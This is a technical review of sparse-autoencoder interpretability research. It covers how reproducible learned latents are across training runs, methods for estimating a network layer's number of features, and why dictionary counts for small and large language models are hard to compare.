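Suppose run A has latents for maths, physics and Arabic script, while run B has latents for science, Arabic script and French, with these cosine similarities:

| | Science (B) | Arabic (B) | French (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (A) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Physics (A) | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Arabic (A) | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

When each latent is matched to its nearest neighbour with a threshold of 0.7, all three of run A's latents match. One-to-one matching pairs "maths" with "science" and leaves "physics" with "French", so only two match. At a threshold of 0.9, only the Arabic latents match, and even they could fail a test based on activations. If both Arabic latents are either on or off, and run B's latent is active on a quarter of the tokens that activate run A's and on no others, their correlation is about 0.5.

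In real dictionaries, the rule for pairing latents makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that one-to-one matching paired most latents with their nearest neighbours. For an image model, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports the same ranking of training methods whether latents are paired by direction or by activation.

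The threshold matters more. A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. No pair reached it when Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of two dictionaries in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. But a cosine of 0.7 does not make two latents interchangeable, as a test in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) helps to show. Li removed a latent's contribution from a layer of an image model, separately removed the contribution of its one-to-one partner from another run, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the partners.

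Li also gives a formula for the squared difference between the two contributions at the layer itself, relative to the first one's squared size:

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the activations, and r is the ratio of their overall sizes. Passing at the layer requires a value of at most 0.25. If c is 0.7, the lowest possible value is 0.51, even when both latents are active on exactly the same inputs.

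### Two separately trained networks

Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer transformer with the same architecture and data but a different random seed, then trained a dictionary of 4,096 latents on it. They compared latents by correlating their activations on the same text and took each latent's best match, because the neurons of one network don't correspond to those of the other, so directions can't be compared. The median correlation was 0.72 for latents and 0.46 for neurons. Latents therefore recurred more reliably than neurons, although each latent had eight times as many candidates to match.

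Latents with similar activations did not always seem to have similar effects. The activations of the two networks' Arabic-script latents had a correlation of 0.91, but their effects on the scores of output tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. Both latents promoted Arabic tokens, and the second correlation was low because they also had small, apparently random effects on many other tokens. When the researchers considered only the token that came next in the text, latents with similar activations generally helped predict the same tokens.

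Half of the latents had a best match below 0.72. The two networks may have learned partly different features, or the two dictionaries may have split the same features differently. This comparison can't separate the two explanations, because both the network and the dictionary changed.

### Two dictionaries for one network

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the same MLP layer in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their starting weights differed. They matched latents between the two SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

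These low shares are consistent with superposition. The two runs share 42% of latents in Pythia-160M, or about 13,800, which is still about 18 for each of the MLP output's 768 dimensions. However, a latent that appears in both runs isn't necessarily a separate feature, because runs with the same training objective can produce the same errors, such as merging "blue" and "square" into one latent.

When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Latents that recurred in more runs had better automated interpretability scores on average, but some that did not recur also scored well. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description had a detection score of 0.87, but the latent's similarity to its match in a second run was only 0.10. This latent would count as a feature under an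 interpretability test, although the second run did not find it.

Agreement fell when the researchers increased the dictionary size or the number of active latents, and rose with longer training. Reconstruction quality is a poor measure of whether an SAE has trained long enough. In one Gemma 2 2B experiment in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), 2% of latents matched a reference SAE with 5 million training tokens and 29% did with 50 million, although reconstruction was close to the reference throughout.

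The type of SAE matters too. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared dictionaries of 16,384 latents for one layer of GPT-2's residual stream. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of other runs contain a latent with a cosine of 0.7 or more to it, and unstable if at most 5% do:

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
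|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |

The L1 penalty gave the most reproducible latents but the worst reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with an L1 penalty than with TopK. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite on Pythia-160M. TopK was among their most consistent designs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between paired latents. Their average includes every latent, and many latents in their L1 SAE were almost never active and had no good counterpart, so the disagreement may come partly from which latents are included. The 0.80 is also close to a best case, because they chose the settings that gave each design its highest agreement.

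The number of latents active at once can determine whether the reproducible latents outnumber the dimensions. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on a 512-dimensional residual stream in Pythia-70M, using three random starts per setting. With 64 active, 64% of the latents, or about 5,300, recurred in both other runs. With 256 active, only 3% did, or about 280. Most of the latents in that setting were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% recurred. In 512 dimensions, a sparse solution can be guaranteed unique only with up to 256 active latents, so poor agreement at that limit is not surprising.

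Lim and colleagues found that latents with close neighbours in their own dictionary recurred most reliably, though they had expected isolated latents to do so. Feature splitting can produce such neighbours, which is another reason not to count every reproducible latent as a separate feature.

### What stays the same when latents change

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs in their main setting to estimate how often each latent recurs. About 1,600 of the 16,384 latents were unstable. These were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for their lower frequency, still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but only to about 8% after 10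 billion tokens.

The directions of the unstable latents, taken together, were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents. The main dimensions from one run also described the unstable latents of other runs well. The researchers conclude that different runs often use different axes for the same subspace, a smaller space within the activation space.

They showed that this can happen with synthetic data in 32 dimensions. Eighty features each had their own direction, while another 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, although all 20 features were real and the runs found the plane.

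The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker because the shared subspace is large. By the researchers' measure, the unstable directions spread over about 59 to 65% of the available dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance of directions spread evenly over the whole space. The overlap suggests shared structure, but it doesn't show that each unstable latent is an arbitrary choice of axis.

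Their control with a randomly initialised GPT-2 is more convincing. The share of latents that were stable across runs fell sharply, even though latents from the random network could still get high interpretability scores. Checking reproducibility can therefore reveal a failure that those scores don't show.

### SAEs designed to be reproducible

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to improve agreement between runs by restricting the decoder. Each decoder direction must be a weighted average of real activation vectors or, in practice, of 32,000 cluster centres computed from them. A relaxed version allows small departures. On the image model DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between paired latents rose from 0.54 for a TopK SAE to 0.93 for the relaxed version, with almost the same explained variance.

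Much of this agreement may come from the starting point. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that every archetypal run began with the same cluster centres as its decoder directions, so the dictionaries were identical before training. When they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same fixed start on DINOv2, the average cosine distance between runs (1 minus the cosine, so lower means more agreement) was 0.07, compared with 0.24 for the archetypal SAE. When they started archetypal SAEs from different random points on Pythia-160M, the distance fell to 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs, so the restriction slowed convergence.

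Brzozowski and Chung found that agreement between runs is evidence about the network only if the runs could have found different features, although they tested only one layer of one language model and a single class of images. Their method, *Aligned Training* (2026), ties each latent's encoder direction more closely to its decoder direction. It increased agreement for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

### A larger pool of features or arbitrary axes

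Two runs may disagree because each one finds only some of a larger pool of real features. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching and tagging some animals and then checking how many tagged ones appear in a second catch. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes the simplest version, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, which multiplies the sizes of the two catches and divides by the overlap. For the Pythia-160M dictionaries, this gives:

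32,768 × 32,768 / 13,763 ≈ 78,000 features

The estimate assumes that every feature is equally likely to appear in a run. Each latent would then have a 42% chance of recurring in any other run, and only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, of latents would be missing from all eight. In fact, 35% were missing, so the simple pool model is wrong. A pool could still exist if some features appear in almost every run and others very rarely, but it would probably hold far more than 78,000 features.

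The other possibility is that latents are arbitrary axes in a stable subspace. Four latents spaced 90 degrees apart in a plane can cover it equally well after being rotated 45 degrees. Each old latent would then have a cosine of 0.71 with its nearest new one, so all four would pass the usual threshold even though none of the axes is special. In larger subspaces, rotation makes latents look unstable, because a direction spread evenly over ten perpendicular axes has a cosine of only 0.32 with each.

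Comparing activations helps rule this out for the stable latents. In the plane, the activations of the old and new latents would correlate at about 0.59 if the data were spread evenly in all directions. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between stable latents and their partners, and at most 0.03 for the second-best partners. Most stable latents therefore seem to be the same latents found again.

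More runs would help explain the unstable latents. If they come from a finite pool, later runs should increasingly find latents that earlier runs found, and the number of distinct latents should level off, whereas if they are arbitrary axes, that number should keep growing. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of latents unique to one run seemed to be approaching a level well above zero, which favours arbitrary axes. But nine runs are too few to rule out a very large pool of rare features.

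If runs disagree only because small dictionaries miss some features, larger dictionaries should also agree more. Song and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. With 80 latents for 800 features, the average cosine between paired latents from different runs was 0.60. With 160 latents for 80 features, it was 0.77, even though the SAEs recovered the true features almost perfectly. The runs still differed because several latents fitted the same feature and different runs kept different ones. On Pythia-160M, agreement fell as the dictionary grew. This is evidence against the idea that runs simply draw from a shared pool of features, although the latents that a larger dictionary adds are also rarer and need more training, which could lower agreement.

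SAE stitching could test individual unstable latents by inserting a latent from one run into the other run's dictionary. The reconstruction error should fall if the latent represents a real feature that the dictionary lacked, and rise if the dictionary already covered the same subspace with different axes.

The two explanations change the count in opposite directions. If the 1,600 unstable latents in the GPT-2 dictionary come from a larger pool of features, they are real features, and this run missed others. If they are arbitrary axes, they should not be counted individually, and the number of features behind them is unknown, since 20 real features can share a single plane. Under either explanation, about 8,550 latents are stable, several times the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

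## Reducing the results to one number

Latents differ in how reliably they recur between runs and in how often they are active. To reduce a layer's features to a single number, a researcher has to decide how much each latent should count. Some researchers weight latents by their activity, while others look for the dictionary size that fits best. Researchers can check the results on synthetic data and board games, where at least some of the true features are known.

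### Weighting latents by their activity

Leonard Bereska and colleagues propose a weighted count in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They run an SAE on many tokens, add up each latent's values, and divide by the total for all latents. This gives each latent a share pᵢ of the activity. They then calculate the entropy H of the shares, which is higher when the activity is spread more evenly, and convert it into an effective number of features F:

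H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₘ ln pₘ)

F = e^H

Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. Ecologists use the formula for F to calculate the effective number of species in an ecosystem, so that a forest with one dominant species and a few rare ones doesn't count as very diverse.

If all live latents have equal shares, F equals the number of live latents. If four live latents have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94, so F is about 2.6. With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, F would be 1.2.

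Weighting latents by activity makes the cutoff for live latents much less important. If 100 latents equally share 99% of the activity and another 1,000 equally share the remaining 1%, the plain count is 1,100 but F is about 108. The disadvantage is that the rare latents may all represent real features. Superposition works best for rare features, so F gives little weight to the features that a layer can most easily hold in superposition.

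Feature splitting can change F more than it changes the plain count. If the latent with a share of 0.7 splits into two latents with shares of 0.35 each, the plain count rises from 4 to 5, while F rises from 2.6 to 4.2.

If features are directions, F can be smaller than the minimum number of neurons needed to carry them without interference, although Bereska and colleagues interpret it as that number. Four features need four dimensions to be at right angles to one another, whatever their shares. If the layer in the example has three neurons, F per neuron is 0.85, but the four directions still have to overlap. A ratio below 1 therefore doesn't rule out superposition, and splitting can raise the ratio above 1 without superposition.

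### What the effective number shows in practice

The researchers tested F on 100 toy models, each of which represented 20 features with five neurons. They varied the sparsity and trained an SAE with 40 latents on each model's activations. F per neuron had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the toy model's weights. By contrast, a formula based on squared weights, applied to the SAEs, gave 0.1 to 0.7 features per neuron, where the expected values were 1 to 4.

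The correlation shows that F ranks these toy models well, but not that its values are right, since an estimate that was always double the true value would have a correlation of 1.

The researchers tested how F changes with dictionary size in networks with 64 neurons that had learned to tell whether a group of four bits contains an odd number of ones. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising, which the researchers attribute to feature splitting. With a penalty of 10, the SAE suppressed the features altogether. So F can be stable across dictionary sizes, but the researcher still has to choose a penalty, and for a real network there is no known answer to check that choice against.

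The researchers also applied F to Pythia-70M, using existing SAEs with 32,768 latents. In the second of its six MLP layers, about 21,000 latents were live, but F was 5,600. A figure caption in the same paper gives the peak for this layer as 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons, and the paper does not explain the difference. The "neurons" in the caption are the 512 dimensions of the MLP layer's output, so the two values correspond to about 11 and 20 features per dimension. The layer has 2,048 actual neurons, so the values correspond to 2.7 and 4.9 features per neuron.

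Across the model, MLP layers had the highest F, followed by the residual stream and then the attention layers. F rose in the early layers, fell in the middle, rose again, and finally dropped.

Bereska and colleagues warn that F is a proxy for the complexity of a representation, not a literal count of features. They recommend using it to compare networks with the same SAE settings. For example, dropout, a training method that randomly switches off neurons, reduced F by up to half in small networks. The researchers suggest that the networks stored each feature in several neurons, which left room for fewer features. If so, dropout can make neurons more polysemantic while reducing superposition. In a network learning modular arithmetic, F fell sharply when the network began to solve problems it had not seen in training. These comparisons need only a consistent measure, although a change in how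 well the SAE fits could also change F.

### Small transformers without superposition

In transformers that reverse or sort short lists, F did not exceed the number of dimensions. Some had been trained in the usual way, and the others came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. The researchers forced the residual stream through fewer and fewer dimensions and measured F each time.

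The compiled transformer for reversing lists started with 45 dimensions but had only about 12 effective features, or 0.3 per dimension. As the researchers removed dimensions, this ratio rose to 1 and then stopped rising. Removing more dimensions also reduced the number of effective features, and eventually the transformer could no longer do the task. The transformer for sorting followed the same pattern, with about 10 effective features. The SAEs had 100 latents, enough for the number of effective features to exceed the number of dimensions.

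The likely explanation is that these tasks lack sparse features. Reversing a list requires much the same operations on every input, so most features are active most of the time and would interfere if their directions overlapped. This fits the theory, but the researchers leave experiments that vary sparsity directly for future work. The ratio of 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because F can stay below the number of dimensions even when directions overlap. The collapse in performance is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the SAE.

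Games may be an intermediate case. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studied an Othello model with 128 dimensions and found that latents were active much more often than in language models. In the late MLP layers, an average of nearly 128 latents were active per token. With 128 dimensions, a sparse solution is guaranteed to be unique only if at most 64 latents are active, so a count from these layers could depend heavily on which solution the SAE found.

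### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

An older method is to train dictionaries of many sizes and look for the size at which their features match. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the company Conjecture proposed it in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They generated toy activations from known features and found, contrary to some initial expectations, that a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty could recover those features.

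They measured recovery by mean max cosine similarity. For each true feature, they took its cosine similarity to the closest latent, then averaged over all the features. The true features of a real network aren't known, so they compared each dictionary with larger ones. Directions that appear in dictionaries of different sizes are less likely to be accidents of one dictionary's size.

The average similarity between true features and a dictionary's latents depends on which set it is averaged over. Suppose there are three true features and six latents. Three latents match the features exactly, and the other three have a cosine of at most 0.5 with any feature. The average cosine between each feature and its closest latent is 1, while the average between each latent and its closest feature is at most 0.75. The first average shows how many features the dictionary has found, but only the second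 is affected by spurious latents.

In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, in *Minor sparse coding update*, applied the method to a tiny language model with a 16-dimensional residual stream and 64 neurons in each MLP layer. The results looked much more like those from toy data than their earlier language model results had. Very tentatively, they estimated that one MLP layer has at least 512 features, or eight per neuron. They had already dropped a related method based on the training loss, which made it hard to tell full recovery from partial recovery, as they explain in *a small update to the sparse coding interim research report*.

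Later work has weakened the case for estimating a total from such comparisons. Peng and colleagues found that most directions in the embedding models they studied persisted in every larger dictionary, but the larger dictionaries kept adding others. Agreement between dictionaries therefore identifies individual latents that persist, but not a dictionary size at which the list is complete. Dictionaries can also agree because they all find the same common features and miss the same rare ones, which would make the total too low.

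### Choosing the shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, choose the dictionary size by description length, the number of bits needed to communicate a layer's activations. Both people in the exchange have the decoder, so the sender only has to specify which latents are active and what their values are. For a dictionary of m latents, with B bits for each value, the length per token is at most about:

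L0 × (B + log₂ m)

One SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on an average token. Each active latent takes 7 bits for its value and 14.6 bits to identify it among the 25,000, so a token takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The comparison unfairly favors the SAE, however, because it explains only 93% of the variance.

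A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active latents for the same error, but each takes more bits to identify. Doubling the dictionary to 50,000 latents adds one bit per active latent, yet the description still gets shorter if L0 falls from 65 to 62. Small differences in L0 can therefore change which dictionary gives the shorter description.

Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the SAE size with the shortest description length as the best. They fix the error they will accept and train SAEs of different sizes that meet it. For each SAE, they reduce the precision of the latent values as far as that error allows, then calculate the description length from the entropy of the values.

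They tried this on images of handwritten digits. The latents looked like whole digits in wide dictionaries with few active latents, and like small fragments in narrow dictionaries with many. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Earlier experiments on synthetic data by Bricken and others found that entropy "bounced" at the correct number of features, and description length showed a similar bounce here. But these SAEs were trained on the images rather than on a network's activations, and the images have no known number of strokes, so the experiment does not show that the method can count a network's features.

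Description length can favour or oppose feature splitting. Suppose "blue" and "square" are each active on 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or it can have three latents that are never active together, for "blue only", "square only" and "blue square". The three latents always give a lower L0. Counting only the bits needed to say which latents are active, the description lengths are:

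| Inputs that are both blue and square | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the features are independent) | 0.94 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 8% (the features usually occur together) | 0.94 bits | 0.69 bits |

If the features are independent, the shortest description keeps them separate, whereas a sparsity penalty would combine them. If they usually occur together, the shortest description includes the combination. This is a sensible way to compress data, but it makes the best dictionary size depend on the text, so the size could change when the researcher switches from news articles to code, even though the network stays the same.

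### Tests with synthetic features

Synthetic data can show whether an SAE with a plausible feature count has found the right features, because the true features are known. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 of their synthetic features equally common, a BatchTopK SAE with 3,200 latents explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. If the SAE's latents were about equally active, the effective number F would be close to the true count of 3,200, even though the SAE had found almost none of the features.

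When the frequencies were unequal, TopK recovered the most features, but at least 1,800 of its latents did not add to the number recovered, because they were duplicates, were mixtures or matched nothing. For the other three SAE types, the number was more than 2,900.

These features were independent of one another, unlike real features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 features active at once. Some features occur together more often than chance, and many can be active only when a more general feature is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". The SAEs had 4,096 latents, so they could represent at most a quarter of the features separately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately made them too small because they expect SAEs for language models to be too small as well.

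Each latent was treated as a detector for the true feature closest to its direction. The best SAE type, Matryoshka, had an average F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the 4,096 most common features scored 0.97. Every feature in this data is a direction, so curved features cannot explain the gap.

Good reconstruction again did not mean a good match with the true features. Matching pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but matched the features poorly. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better but matched the features worse.

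The benchmark also measures uniqueness, which is the number of different true features that are the closest match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. If two latents are closest to "dog", one to "cat" and one to "car", uniqueness is ¾. This detects duplicates but not spurious latents, because even a meaningless direction is closest to some feature. If 4,096 random directions each had an equal chance of being closest to any of the 16,384 features, they would match about 3,600 different ones, for a uniqueness of nearly 0.9, even though their cosine with the closest feature would typically be only about 0.15. A count of distinct matches should therefore include only those above a minimum similarity.

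F depends on the features' values, which an SAE can get wrong even when its directions are correct. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features in two dimensions. The first has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. If their values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with exactly the right three directions can rebuild this vector perfectly with latent values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second value is then 80% too low and the third feature is missing, so the shares used to calculate F would be wrong. These errors disappear when features are so rare that two are almost never active together.

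### Tests on chess and Othello

Board games allow a test on trained networks. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on a chess model and as many on an Othello model. The models were trained only on lists of moves, but linear probes can recover the positions of the pieces from their activations. The researchers tested for 768 properties in chess, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, and 128 in Othello.

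They scored the dictionaries in two ways. Coverage takes the single latent that best detects each property and averages the F1 scores. Board reconstruction combines latents. For each property, it uses every latent that is right at least 95% of the time when active, and predicts the property whenever any of them is active. These are the best scores:

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
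|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The dictionaries contain most of the information about the board, but detecting one property reliably usually takes several latents. One latent might respond to a knight on f3 in common openings and another to the same knight later in the game. Counting both latents would overstate the number of board properties, but counting only the properties that a single latent detects reliably would miss many that the dictionaries capture.

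Dictionaries with 8,192 latents did better on these tests than those with 4,096, although reconstruction error and sparsity did not distinguish the two sizes.

The test can show which known properties a dictionary has missed, but it is much less useful for identifying spurious latents. Many latents tracked surface properties, such as whether a certain token was present. These properties are not on the researchers' list, but the network does represent its tokens, so such latents can be correct.

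The probes give a count that doesn't depend on a dictionary. Shi and colleagues define the packing degree as the largest number of features with overlapping directions that a given kind of decoder can read to within a given error, divided by the number of dimensions. Of the 768 chess properties, 32 never occur because pawns cannot stand on the first or last row. The residual stream has 512 dimensions, so if the probes read the other 736 properties accurately enough, the packing degree is at least 1.4.

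The average F1 score of 0.98 suggests that most of them would pass. This is good evidence for superposition in the residual stream, but the model may store some properties as combinations of fewer, simpler features that a probe can separate. The stream is also narrower than a typical MLP layer, so 736 properties would not necessarily outnumber the neurons.

### What a reported count should state

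Each of these numbers depends on choices that the number itself doesn't reveal. For other researchers to check a count, its report should state:

- The model, the layer, and the point where the researchers read the activations, along with the width there. In Pythia-70M, the same F of 5,600 is 11 per output dimension but fewer than three per MLP neuron.
- The type and size of the SAE, its L0 or sparsity penalty, the amount of training, and the counts at several other dictionary sizes.
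- The text, the number of tokens, and how often a latent has to be active to count as live.
- What the number counts: live latents, interpretable ones, reproducible ones, or ones that affect the output. For all but the first, this includes the test and the pass mark.
- How the researchers handled duplicates and split latents, including any similarity threshold.
- The number of training runs and how much the count varied between them.
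- The result of the same procedure on controls, such as the two SAEs with random weights that Chanin tested alongside trained ones.
- For a claim of superposition, the kind of decoder and the error allowed.

Bricken and colleagues' count of 3,636 live latents for 512 neurons meets enough of these conditions for other researchers to check it. They would also need a threshold for interpretability and a rule for counting duplicates to check whether 3,636 is the number of features.

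## Comparing counts between small and large models

The count of 3,636 live latents came from a 512-neuron layer in a very small transformer. Researchers have since trained dictionaries with millions of latents on commercial language models. Larger models may well represent more features, but the larger counts aren't evidence of this, because the researchers chose the dictionary sizes and trained and tested the dictionaries differently.

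### Published dictionaries

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of three sizes on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained many smaller dictionaries on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The table sets these beside the main dictionary for the one-layer transformer and two that Gao and colleagues trained:

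| Model and layer | Width | Latents | Latents per dimension | Dead | Check of interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, MLP neurons | 512 | 4,096 | 8 | 4% | Blind scoring by one person, and automated scores |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 768 | 131,072 | 171 | Almost none | Automated scores and token patterns |
| Qwen3-1.7B, three places in every layer | Not stated | 16K or 65K in each place | Not stated | Not stated | Steering with one latent |
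| Claude 3 Sonnet, residual stream | Unpublished | 1.0, 4.2 and 33.6 million | Unknown | 2%, 35% and 65% | Automated scores for 100 random latents |
| GPT-4, residual stream | Unpublished | 16 million | Unknown | 7% | Tests for 61 known properties, and reading examples |

The ratio of latents to dimensions for Claude 3 Sonnet depends on a guess about the size of its residual stream. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* assumes 12,000 dimensions, as in GPT-3, which gives 83, 333 and 2,833 latents per dimension for its three dictionaries. Another guess in the post, about 8,200 dimensions, would raise the last figure to about 4,100. Only about 12 million latents in the largest dictionary are live, or roughly 1,000 to 1,400 per dimension.

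Larger models don't always get larger dictionaries. Gao and colleagues also trained a dictionary of about two million latents on GPT-2 small, or about 2,700 per dimension. That is about 30 times as many latents as He and colleagues used in any one dictionary for Qwen3-8B, which has over 60 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

The "millions" in He and colleagues' title make sense only as a total over many dictionaries. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, and they read its activations at three places in each layer, or 84 in total. Training one 16K dictionary at each place gives about 1.4 million latents, while training one 65K dictionary at each gives about 5.5 million for the same network. Either total can count a feature many times, because directions persist in the residual stream from layer to layer.

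The word "interpretable" in the title has even less support. He and colleagues base it on a case study, in which they picked one latent from each of two models and used it to make that model refuse requests. In Qwen3-4B, this raised refusals of unsafe requests in one test set from 69% to 95%, but it also raised refusals of safe ones from 3% to 52%. The latent clearly affects refusal, but it is little evidence about whether the millions of others are interpretable, and He and colleagues didn't score a sample of them.

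### Why the raw numbers do not compare

Compute largely determines how many latents researchers can train in a dictionary. Templeton and colleagues looked for the numbers of latents and training steps that gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. As compute increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. A laboratory with more compute would therefore report more latents for the same model.

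Gao and colleagues consider this way of choosing a size "arguably unprincipled", because a larger dictionary can more easily reach a lower error without having better latents. They also trained dictionaries until the error stopped improving, which shows the best reconstruction their method can reach at each size if compute doesn't matter. Ideally, they would use an amount of training between these two approaches. They didn't have enough compute to train the largest GPT-4 dictionary until it stopped improving.

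The amount of training text per latent also differs. Bricken and colleagues trained 4,096 latents on 8 billion tokens, about two million per latent, while Gao and colleagues trained 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, about 2,400 per latent. In the larger dictionary, latents for known properties began to appear only after about 10 billion tokens, more than the smaller dictionary's entire training set.

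Researchers disagree about how much more text a larger dictionary needs. Gao and colleagues estimate that, for GPT-4, a dictionary ten times as large would need about 4.5 times as much text. Templeton and colleagues reason that each latent needs a fixed number of examples, which would mean ten times as much.

A larger dictionary will also have a smaller share of latents above a fixed activity threshold if its latents are active less often. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token in each of the Claude dictionaries, so the average live latent was active at most about once in 3,400 tokens in the smallest dictionary and once in 39,000 in the largest. On the usual sample of 10 million tokens, 98% of the latents in the smallest dictionary were live but only 35% of those in the largest, so the largest had about 11 times as many live latents despite being 32 times the size. The training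 method matters too, since 93% of the 16 million latents in the GPT-4 dictionary were live.

The share of latents that pass a fixed threshold for interpretability can rise with dictionary size and fall with model size. Gao and colleagues described latents for GPT-2 small with short token patterns, such as a particular word followed by any token and then another word. On average, latents in larger dictionaries were easier to describe this way, probably because they were narrower, but the method captures only simple patterns. The researchers thought most of the GPT-2 latents looked interpretable even on randomly chosen activations, whereas many random activations of GPT-4 latents still had no single clear meaning.

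### How common a concept has to be

Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts had their own latent in the Claude dictionaries. They gave the model a short text that ended with a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that were most active on the last token. Claude described each latent, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. For Feynman, "mid-20th-century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would be just specific enough to count, but "mid-20th-century physicists" would be too broad.

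They did this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each group, and counted how often each name appeared in text like the SAE's training data. Common elements almost always had a latent, while rare ones usually did not. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent was slightly below:

1 / number of live latents

This frequency is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary and a little less than one in a million for the smallest. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the results for the three dictionaries fell on nearly the same curve. If the relation continued, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

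A missing latent doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in the largest dictionary the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They take this as a sign that the model has many more features than they found.

The model could also represent some boroughs by combining other features. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City. A larger dictionary might then give such a place its own latent without finding a new feature. In Claude, larger dictionaries seem to both split existing latents and find new features. One latent for San Francisco became two in the middle dictionary and 11 in the largest, while a group of latents for earthquakes in the two larger dictionaries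 had no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

It is also unclear whether a rare concept lacks a latent because the SAE's training text had too few examples of it, or because Claude's did and Claude never formed a feature for it. The two sets of text were very similar, so a name that was rare in one was rare in the other.

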